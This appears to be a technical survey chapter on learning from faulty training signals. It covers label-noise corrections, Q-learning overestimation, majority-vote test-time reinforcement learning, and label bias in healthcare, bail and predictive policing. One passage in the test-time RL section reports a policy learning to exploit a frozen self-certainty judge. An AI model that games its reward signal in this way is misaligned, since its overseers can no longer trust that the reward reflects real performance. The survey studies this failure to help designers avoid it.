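| 60% | 0% | never reached |

Suppose annotators miss 40% of the positives and make no other mistakes. In a group where the true share of positives is p = 0.7, the share labeled positive is 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.42. The learner therefore predicts "negative" for the group and is wrong 70% of the time, while predicting "positive" would be wrong 30% of the time. More data only makes the learner's estimate of 0.42 more precise.

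As with the faulty scale, validation on the same kind of labels favours the wrong answer. On these cases, the measured error is 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative", which reverses the ranking that random flips had left unchanged.

Except in the last row of the table, the damage is limited to ambiguous cases. If the features determine the class completely, every p is 0 or 1, and a threshold of 0.83 separates them as well as 0.5 does. In the last row, annotators record most positives as negative, so the learner never predicts "positive", even when the true class is certain.

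### Corrections for known error rates

If the designers know the two rates, they can correct for the shift. In the example, q = 0.6p, so a true probability of 0.5 becomes a recorded probability of 0.3, and the learner should predict "positive" wherever q exceeds 0.3. In general the correct threshold for q is (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. Natarajan and colleagues build this threshold into training by weighting the mistakes. In the example, a mistake on a recorded positive gets a weight of 0.7 and one on a recorded negative gets 0.3, because a recorded negative may well be a missed positive. They prove that with these weights the expected weighted error is again a constant plus a positive multiple of the true error, so both rank classifiers in the same order.

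Their other method corrects the loss itself. Write ℓ(+) for the loss that an output would incur if the label were positive, and ℓ(−) for the loss if it were negative. The corrected losses are

- for a recorded positive, [(1 − ρ₋) · ℓ(+) − ρ₊ · ℓ(−)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋);
- for a recorded negative, [(1 − ρ₊) · ℓ(−) − ρ₋ · ℓ(+)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

With ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0, these reduce to [ℓ(+) − 0.4 · ℓ(−)]/0.6 for a recorded positive and ℓ(−) for a recorded negative. Annotators record a true positive correctly with probability 0.6, which contributes ℓ(+) − 0.4 · ℓ(−) to the average loss, and as negative with probability 0.4, which contributes 0.4 · ℓ(−). The sum is ℓ(+), the loss that a correct label would have given. Annotators always record a true negative correctly, so its loss is ℓ(−). The corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true loss, even though the labels themselves are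 unchanged.

If the loss simply counts mistakes, the corrected values are as follows.

| Recorded label | Loss for predicting "positive" | Loss for predicting "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.67 | 1.67 |
| Negative | 1 | 0 |

Annotators label 42% of the cases with p = 0.7 as positive and 58% as negative. The average corrected loss equals the true error rate for each prediction: 0.42 · (−0.67) + 0.58 · 1 = 0.30 for "positive" and 0.42 · 1.67 = 0.70 for "negative".

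The correction removes the bias but amplifies the random error, because the losses now range from −0.67 to 1.67 instead of from 0 to 1. In Natarajan and colleagues' bound, the term that depends on the model's flexibility grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). Keeping that term the same size typically takes 2.8 times as much data when the two rates sum to 0.4, and 100 times as much when they sum to 0.9. Subtracting one loss from another can also make the result harder to minimise. The corrected squared and logistic losses keep the bowl shape that leads an optimiser to the minimum, but the corrected hinge loss, used in support vector machines, generally does not.

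Patrini and colleagues extended the method to any number of classes. They put the error rates in a transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that annotators record class i as class j. For the example above, with positive first, the rows are (0.6, 0.4) and (0, 1). Their backward correction multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T. In the example, the inverse has rows (1.67, −0.67) and (0, 1), the same coefficients as before. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* confirms that the backward correction and the unbiased loss are the same method.

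The forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction that goes into it. It takes three steps:

- The model outputs its probabilities for the true classes, for instance p for positive and 1 − p for negative.
- Multiplication by T turns them into probabilities for the recorded labels, here 0.6p for "positive" and 1 − 0.6p for "negative".
- The loss compares these converted probabilities with the label that the annotators recorded.

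In the group where annotators record 42% as positive, the loss is lowest when 0.6p = 0.42, so the model learns p = 0.7. After training, the designers drop the conversion and use p directly.

The backward correction has the stronger guarantee because its average equals the true loss for every possible output. The forward correction only guarantees the same minimum, and only if the model is flexible enough to reach it. But the forward correction usually did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments with neural networks, perhaps because it avoids inverting T. If annotators flip 45% of the labels in each of two classes, the inverse contains entries of 5.5 and −4.5, so a single corrected label can move the parameters much further than an uncorrected one. Researchers have since applied the same algebra to rewards from fallible checkers.

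### Where the error rates come from

Both corrections need T, which designers rarely know. They can estimate it by carefully relabeling a sample and counting the mistakes. If ρ₊ = 0.4, a sample of 600 examples whose true label is positive gives an estimate of ρ₊ with a standard error of two percentage points.

Patrini and colleagues also show how to estimate T from the faulty labels alone, using anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to a given class. At an anchor point for the positive class, p = 1 and the formula for q reduces to 1 − ρ₊, so a recorded share of 60% there means that annotators miss 40% of positives. To find anchor points, the designers first train a network on the faulty labels without correction. For each class, they pick the input where the network gives that label the highest probability, and they use the network's probabilities at that input as a row of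 T. Then they train again with the corrected loss.

Without anchor points, the recorded labels don't determine the error rates. If the share of cases labelled positive never exceeds 60% for any input, annotators may be missing 40% of cases that are certainly positive, or they may be labelling perfectly in a domain where no case has more than a 60% chance of being positive. Both possibilities predict the same labels but require different classifiers. Im and Grigas (below) cite later methods that avoid anchor points or explicit noise rates, but these still assume that the error rate depends only on the class.

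An imperfect anchor point leaves part of the bias in place. If the clearest positive in the data has p = 0.9, its recorded share is 0.54, and the designers estimate that annotators miss 46% of positives. They then set the threshold for q at 0.27 instead of 0.3, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.45. This is much closer to the correct 0.5 than the uncorrected 0.83 is, but collecting more labels will not remove the remaining error. The first network's estimates of the recorded shares can also be wrong. Patrini and colleagues often recovered T well, but on a digit-recognition task with heavy noise, accuracy was 97.3% with the true matrix and 64.9% with the estimated one.

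### Errors that depend on the example

An annotator is more likely to mislabel a blurred photograph than a sharp one of the same object. In the instance-dependent model, each input x has its own error rates, so a single matrix T cannot describe them. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) cites a statistical test that rejected the class-conditional assumption on real datasets.

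Angluin and Laird had already noticed that a learner can prefer a wrong rule even when fewer than half of the labels are wrong. In customs terms, their example has two kinds of traveller, all of them smugglers. The first kind make up 10% of travellers and hide their goods so well that the official records 60% of these travellers as innocent. The official also records 48% of the second kind as innocent. Overall, 49.2% of the records are wrong, so the correct rule, that everyone is a smuggler, disagrees with 49.2% of them. A rule that calls only the first kind innocent disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner chooses it and lets 10% of the smugglers through.

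The formula for random flips explains the reversal. If e(x) is the official's error rate for travellers of kind x, being wrong about them changes a rule's measured error by their share of all travellers multiplied by 1 − 2e(x). For the first kind this is 0.1 · (1 − 1.2) = −0.02, so being wrong about them lowers the measured error. The official cannot detect this from the records, because a group with 40% of its records marked "smuggler" could be smugglers whom the official misses 60% of the time or innocent travellers whom the official accuses 40% of the time.

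Im and Grigas proved that learning can fail even when most labels are right. Their construction has three kinds of input. The first is certainly positive and the third certainly negative, so both classes have anchor points. In one version, 62.5% of the second kind are truly positive, and annotators record a fifth of those positives as negative. In the other version, 37.5% are truly positive, and annotators record a fifth of the negatives as positive. Either way, annotators record half of the second kind as positive, although only one in eight of these labels is wrong. The correct prediction for the second kind is "positive" in the first version and "negative" in the other, but a learner cannot distinguish the two versions from any number of such labels. The anchor points do not help, because a learner cannot infer the error rates for the second kind from the error rates at those points.

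Im and Grigas use this construction to derive an error floor. If the two error rates at any input can add up to ρ, then for every learning method and every amount of data there is a case in which the expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least ρ/16. With the construction's ρ of 0.4, the floor is 2.5 percentage points. This is a worst case, and the excess error will be smaller on many real datasets. Im and Grigas also prove that ordinary training, with no correction, ends up at most 3ρ above the best classifier in its family when the loss counts mistakes and data is unlimited. Their conclusion that no method can improve on ordinary training without further assumptions holds only up to a constant factor, because the two bounds differ by a factor of 48. At ρ = 0.4 the upper bound is 120%, so it guarantees nothing about the error.

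### Bounded noise and trusted labels

Some assumptions about the annotators remove the floor. If annotators are equally likely to mislabel a positive and a negative at each input, and do so less than half the time, the recorded share of positives is above one half exactly where the true share is. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan proved in 2018 that the best classifier is then the same for faulty and correct labels. The bounded or Massart noise model lets the two error rates differ, but requires that the features determine the true class and that every error rate stays below a limit under one half. Most recorded labels at each input are then correct. Both assumptions exclude the customs example, where one group has an error rate of 60%, and Im and Grigas's construction, where the classes overlap and the annotators' errors go only one way. Designers have to justify these assumptions from knowledge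 of the annotators, because the recorded labels for a group with 60% errors can look exactly like those for a group with 40%.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, need only a weaker assumption and some trusted labels. They allow the classes to overlap and the error rates to vary from input to input, provided that the two rates at any input add up to less than 1 and the designers know an upper limit for each. Suppose annotators never miss more than 20% of positives and never mislabel more than 20% of negatives. An input where "positive" is the better prediction must then have a recorded share of positives of at least 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4. So "negative" is certainly the better prediction wherever the share is below 0.4, and by the same reasoning "positive" is better wherever it exceeds 0.6. Cheng and colleagues call examples relabelled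 in this way "distilled".

Inputs with recorded shares between 0.4 and 0.6 remain undecided, including the ambiguous input in Im and Grigas's construction, whose share is exactly 0.5. Cheng and colleagues have experts label a random sample of these inputs. Because the sample is small, the difficult inputs are underrepresented in the new training set, so training gives them more weight. Song and colleagues describe a later method that uses distilled examples to estimate a transition matrix for instance-dependent noise.

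The less the designers know, the wider the undecided band. Its width is half the sum of the two limits, so it covers a fifth of the range of recorded shares when both limits are 20%, and two fifths when both are 40%. If the assumed limits are too low, the method distils some examples with the wrong label. The method also needs accurate estimates of the recorded shares, which are hard to obtain for rare inputs.

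Trusted labels can be used to answer questions that faulty labels can't, no matter how many are collected. In Im and Grigas's construction, the majority among about 40 correct labels for the second kind of input identifies the right world 95% of the time. But a real dataset may contain thousands of such groups with different error rates, and each group needs its own trusted labels unless there is some link between them. The experts who provide the trusted labels also must not share the annotators' faults, such as misreading the same blurred photographs.

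## Training on the learner's own estimates (from 1993)

The wrong labels in the previous section came from annotators, but a learner can also produce part of its own training signal by treating its current estimates as correct. This saves the cost of collecting labels, but it also turns purely random errors into a bias, because a learner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high.

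Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, trains in this way. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When the action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a short way towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only r comes from the environment, while the rest is the learner's own highest estimate, discounted by γ.

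### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the new state offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the learner's estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates still averages 1.54. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the training target averages 1.39 instead of 0. An agent that could collect a guaranteed reward of 1 elsewhere would learn to enter this worthless state instead. Experience doesn't readily correct the mistake, because each new target also uses the highest of ten noisy estimates.

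Thrun and Schwartz described this effect in 1993. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports their result that errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε raise the target by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the maximum increase is 0.3 for two actions and 0.74 for ten.

The bias also accumulates, because the inflated value of one state enters the target for the state before it. If the estimates are already too high by b on average, and new errors of the same size as before appear at every update, the bias after the next update is 0.9 · (b + 1.54). Starting from zero, the bias reaches 1.39 after one round of updates, 2.6 after two and 9.0 after ten, and it settles at about 13.9.

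This calculation assumes that the noise never shrinks. If the learner stores a separate value for every state and action, and its step sizes shrink as Robbins and Monro required, the noise dies out and so does the bias. A neural network shares its parameters between states and usually keeps some error, so the bias can last. Ten equally good actions are also an extreme case. If one action were worth 5 more than the other nine, it would almost always have the highest estimate, and the bias would almost disappear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) notes that overestimation isn't always harmful, and may even help when the actions differ widely in value.

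### Two estimates instead of one

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates with independent errors. One set selects the action, and the other supplies its value. In the ten-action example, the first set still overestimates the selected action's value by 1.54, but the second set's error for that action averages zero, so the bias disappears.

If the actions differ in value, double Q-learning underestimates the best action's value instead. Take two actions worth 1 and 0, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The worse action has the higher estimate in the selecting set 24% of the time, so double Q-learning's estimate averages 0.76, when the better action is worth 1. Ordinary Q-learning's estimate would average 1.20. Underestimates tend to do less harm, however. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains that overestimates are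 more likely to spread, because the learner selects the actions that look best.

The repair depends on the two sets having independent errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, a bias of 0.77 would remain, half of the original. Double DQN, the 2015 version for deep networks, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the other estimate, so their errors are related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trained two sets of values instead. Across 57 Atari games, this reduced overestimation further and gave better aggregate scores than Double DQN.

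In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a more cautious correction for tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints. One network, the actor, selects the action, and two others, the critics, estimate its value. The target uses the lower estimate. The table gives the resulting bias when all actions have a true value of 0 and the actor selects the one that the first critic rates highest.

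| Number of actions | Highest estimate | Double Q-learning | Lower of two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | −0.05 |

With ten actions, the second critic's estimate is nearly always the lower one, and the bias is small. With one action, there is no selection to correct for, and taking the lower of two unbiased estimates makes the result too low. The same happens with any number of actions if the actor's choice doesn't depend on the critics' errors, for instance because the actor changes too slowly to follow them. A bias of −0.56 repeated at every update grows to about −5.1 with a discount of 0.9.

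*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) makes the amount of caution adjustable. The method keeps several estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. In the ten-action example, the bias falls from 1.54 to 0.67 with two estimates per action and to almost zero with four. With more than four, the bias would become negative. The best number depends on how many actions are close in value, which the designers usually don't know. Averaging four estimates instead would halve the original bias to 0.77, but averaging any finite number would still leave some bias.

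### Pseudo-labels

Classifiers can also train on their own predictions. In pseudo-labelling, which Lee proposed for neural networks in 2013, a network first trains on a small labelled set and then predicts labels for unlabelled examples. The method adds the most confident predictions to the training data as if they were correct.

Suppose the network gives a group of inputs a 0.6 probability of being positive, and 60% of them really are. Training on the true labels would leave that probability unchanged, because the gradients from the positives and negatives cancel. The pseudo-labels, however, are all positive, so the average loss gradient with respect to the log-odds is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Training therefore pushes the probability towards 1, even though the network has learned nothing new about these inputs.

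A confidence threshold helps if confident predictions are mostly right, but confident mistakes also pass it and become labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, describe the same confirmation bias in language models that vote on their own answers. Reusing outputs as training data also contributed to the spread of OpenAI's goblins.

### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

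Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied this idea to reasoning problems. As in the runs described earlier, they rewarded agreement with the majority answer. They sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Because the majority answer serves as the label, the method can train on the test questions themselves. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. Gupta and Joshi warn that this model may have seen the problems before, which would make such gains unreliable. But Llama-3.1-8B, from a different model family, also improved, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

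At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit". A wrong response should receive a reward of 0, and it does even when the label is also wrong, as long as the two differ. They usually differed because the untrained model's wrong answers were so varied that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses.

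Suppose 16% of the responses to a question agree on one wrong answer, 5% are correct, and 79% give various other wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong label, but 79% of the rewards are still right. These rewards don't teach the model the correct answer, because every response that earns a 1 is wrong. GRPO credits each of those responses with +2.29 and every other response, including the correct ones, with −0.44. Reward accuracy can therefore be 92% even when, on many questions, all the positive credit goes to a wrong answer.

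Some of the benefit must come from something other than correct labels. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all of its initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and another competition, AMC 2023, had improved. One explanation they cite is that early training mainly teaches the model the expected output format, which helps on all problems.

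They also derived that fully optimising the majority reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. A single training step goes only part of the way, but further steps push in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is right. In a test on one problem, with 1,024 responses per step, the share of the majority answer rose from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10 and 99.8% at step 50.

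As the responses converge, the lucky hits disappear. Once all the responses to a question agree, their rewards are correct exactly when the majority answer is correct, so reward accuracy drops to the share of questions with a correct majority. In the AIME run, it would have fallen from 92% to 37% if the responses had fully converged with label accuracy still at its initial level. It stayed above 75% because they didn't fully converge and the labels improved during training.

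### Short runs and long runs

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for longer and on more problems, about 17,000 in mathematics. At first the majority reward worked as well as true answers or better, but then test scores fell while the reward kept rising. The fall in reward accuracy mentioned earlier, from about 0.80 to 0.48, took roughly one pass through a set of this size at 64 problems per step. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

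The model collapsed sooner with more votes, within 220 steps with 16 responses per question and within 180 with 32, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45% of the time, a majority of nine votes is wrong in 62% of cases, and a majority of 1,001 votes is wrong in 99.9%.

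Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. One is chance variation in a finite vote, which they reduce by updating more cautiously where the vote is unreliable. The other is a model whose most likely answer is wrong, which they say designers generally can't identify without outside supervision. Chance can still have lasting effects, because when two answers are nearly tied, random variation in an early vote can decide which one training reinforces.

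The size of the training set also matters. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, the model never collapsed with 32 or 128 problems but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model's answers came to agree with each other almost completely, yet its true reward stayed high. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems but mostly preserves its general behaviour. The model moved only about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The success on AIME 2024 therefore doesn't show that the method would work on a large training set.

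Rewards for confidence don't require a vote, but they have their own faults. One such reward is the probability the model gives its whole response. This is the product of its token probabilities, so it favours short responses. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a hundred-token response scores 0.00003. He et al. found that training on this reward made the model's answers much too short. Rewards for low average uncertainty per token led to repetition instead, since repeated text is easy to predict. Training on self-certainty, which rewards token probabilities that are far from uniform, deteriorated more slowly.

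Using a frozen copy of the model to judge confidence keeps the judge from drifting along with the policy, but the policy can still learn to exploit it. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, this happened to a frozen self-certainty judge by about step 100, while a judge that was updated with the policy held up for all 150 steps. Self-certainty rewards still collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

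### A small amount of outside checking

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models with majority labels, then repeated the training with the wrong labels masked out. The unmasked runs improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while the masked runs stayed stable. The comparison identifies wrong labels as the cause, but masking isn't a practical remedy because it requires the true answers.

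They then obtained true answers for a limited share of the problems. Choosing these problems at random didn't prevent collapse. The best results came from choosing problems where the true answer would change the GRPO credits most. Suppose five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are correct, using the true answer reverses the sign of every credit. The size of this change, measured as the Euclidean length of the difference between the two lists of credits, is 5.7. If none is correct, using the true answer sets all the credits to zero, a change of only 2.8. A label is therefore most useful where the model sometimes gives the right answer but more often gives the same wrong one.

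Designers can't calculate this change without the true answer, so the practical version of the method trains small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activations, response lengths and voting pattern. It also discards problems whose majority label looks unreliable but which aren't worth the cost of a true answer. With true answers for 20% of the problems, the method consistently beat majority voting alone and closed much of the gap to training with true answers for all of them.

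In some fields, a mechanical check can replace the bought answers. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a majority vote among the model's answers selects one, and the model earns the normal reward for it only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms it. Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training with true answers on averages over nine benchmarks. For one of three models, the average was 35.40 with the Lean check and 35.56 with true answers. Only 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were correct, but its errors came from translating problems into formal statements and proving them, and a wrong answer didn't become more likely to pass simply because the model gave it more often.

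## Labels that record a different quantity from the one intended (from 2016)

A label can be accurate and still mislead a learner if it records something other than the target. Designers often cannot observe the target, so they train on whatever an institution has already recorded. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British welfare department that wanted to detect fraud and used as its label whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. Inaccuracies are easier to establish than fraud, but many are honest mistakes. When such a label differs systematically from the target, researchers call the problem label bias. Checking the labels more carefully doesn't remove it, because the labels are already correct for the quantity they record.

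### Health costs as a stand-in for medical need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. Its inputs include diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

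The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, using their health records to measure how ill they were in the year of the prediction. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. These measurements are a useful check because the count of conditions may miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who see doctors less often.

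The scores did, however, predict cost almost equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and work commitments, and to lower trust in doctors and unequal treatment by them.

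Suppose, for simplicity, that a health system spends $2,000 per condition on White patients and $1,500 on Black patients. A perfect predictor of cost gives the same score, $6,000, to a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. Its error on held-out costs is zero for both groups. A score that ranked the two patients by need would do worse on the same test. Accuracy on held-out costs therefore could not reveal the fault, and improving it would only reproduce the spending disparity more exactly. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that, for this reason, the model would have passed a conventional validity check.

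Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors in the same way but with different labels, and tested them on patients held out from training. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Share who are Black |
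|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost and health predictors each do best on the quantity they predict, so which one looks better depends on the test label. Replacing costs with chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically marked for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

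The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those they enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the label combined health and cost instead, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

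A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Designers can switch to a better label only if someone has recorded one. A small sample may be enough to compare candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that its method identified the least biased of these three labels from 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that leaving out some inputs can help when there is no better label. For instance, distance from a hospital may help to predict spending without indicating illness. Adding it would then improve a cost model's results on the designers' own test, which measures how well it predicts spending, but make the model a worse guide to need.

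### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

The hospital's records contained a cost for every patient, but in many other settings an earlier decision determines whether a label exists. A bank observes repayment only on the loans it granted, and a court observes whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge released them. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced this problem to machine learning in 2017 under the name "selective labels". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates it to an older problem in medicine, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. In that problem, doctors send only some patients for a definitive test, which can bias estimates of how well a cheaper test works.

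Suppose 100 defendants have files that look identical, but the judge learns in court that 50 of them have a stable home and releases only those. Of the 50 released, 10% reoffend, while 50% of the others would have done so if released. A model trained on the released defendants learns a risk of 10% for this kind of file, and tests on held-out data give the same figure because those data also come only from released defendants. If the court relied on the model and released all 100, 30% would reoffend. Lenders face the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for everyone who applies.

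If the files don't show what the judge saw, the data show only that the true reoffending rate is between 5% and 55%, because five of the released defendants reoffended and anywhere from none to all 50 of the detained ones might have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for problems of this kind, and exact answers under two further assumptions. The first is that the decision is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features. The second is that people with any given features have some chance of either decision. The example meets the second assumption, since the judge released half of the defendants with identical files. It doesn't meet the first, because the decision depended on whether the defendant had a stable home, which is linked to reoffending and isn't recorded in the files.

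Differences between judges can narrow the range. If courts assign cases at random and a more lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 such defendants, only 20 outcomes are missing and the range shrinks from 50 points to 20. Experts can also estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients whose treatment prevented doctors from observing whether they would have recovered. It evaluates models on these patients separately from patients with known outcomes. If the experts share the beliefs that guided the treatment, their estimates could still bring back the original bias.

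*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a model that decides whom to accept and receives outcome data only for those people. As a result, some of its errors are more likely to be corrected than others. If a lending model rates a group of applicants too highly, the bank grants the loans and the defaults reveal the error, but if it rates the group too low, the bank grants no loans and gets no repayment data to correct it.

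### Crime records and the patrols that produce them

Decisions can also change how many labels each group receives. Police record more crime where they patrol, so a department that sends patrols where it has recorded the most crime will add more records there. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined this loop using drug crime in Oakland, California. Police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

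They gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime-prediction software, and had it choose areas for extra patrols on each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. They then simulated the effect of the patrols by adding 20% to the crimes recorded in each targeted area. As the algorithm took in these extra records, it predicted a growing gap in crime between the targeted areas and the rest.

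Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day, the department

- draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district;
- adds another ball of that colour if the officer discovers a crime.

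Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in either district. If it is in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black one, so the next recorded crime is in A with probability 2/3. After two recorded crimes, the splits 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2 each have probability 1/3. After 100, all 101 possible splits are equally likely. About half the time, one district has at least three quarters of the new records. If the department tossed a coin each day instead, a split that uneven would almost never occur.

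The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. When the urn starts with many balls, the final share stays close to the initial one. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379 incidents. If their true crime rates were equal, the first area would still receive between 59% and 65% of patrols in the long run, with 95% probability. The share does not tend back towards one half, because an area with 62% of the records gets 62% of the patrols and, on average, 62% of the new records.

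If the rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually receives every patrol, but this can take a very long time when the rates are close. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the rates are 10% and 11%. If both districts started with the same large number of records, the district with the 11% rate would typically reach 60% of patrols only when the total number of records had grown about seventyfold. The process is faster if old records expire, as they do in PredPol's system. In a simulation in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, nearly all patrols went to one of the two Oakland areas within 1,000 days, although it had only 56.7% of their estimated drug crime.

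Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true rates, the paper's formula gives a final share of about 60% for the same two areas. The error is much smaller, but this result assumes that residents in both areas are equally likely to call the police.

Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data by discarding some of the records. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the department discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, it then keeps equal numbers of records from A and B on average, because 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.1 · 0.9. In simulations, both the urn and PredPol's algorithm then moved to about the right shares, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The method works because the department knows how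 often it sent the officer to each district. It doesn't correct for officers who are more likely to record the same offence in one district than in the other.

Both studies are simulations, and The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not use any predictions that PredPol had given to police. It also found few independent reviews of such software, because the companies had not released their raw data. Another objection is that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. Lum's reply for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, explains that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it. Lum also argues that targeted patrols would make even representative records unrepresentative. The simulations support her argument about the mechanism, but they don't establish how large the effect was in any city.

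### Reweighting the records

The police department can correct its records because it knows its own patrol schedule. Designers who train on past human judgements usually don't know how the bias arose, so they must make an assumption about it. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that unbiased labels exist and satisfy a fairness condition that the designers choose. One such condition is demographic parity, which requires a group to have the same rate of positive labels as the whole population. They also assume that the people who assigned the recorded labels tried to be accurate, so these labels are as close to the unbiased ones as their degree of unfairness allows. They define closeness as a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

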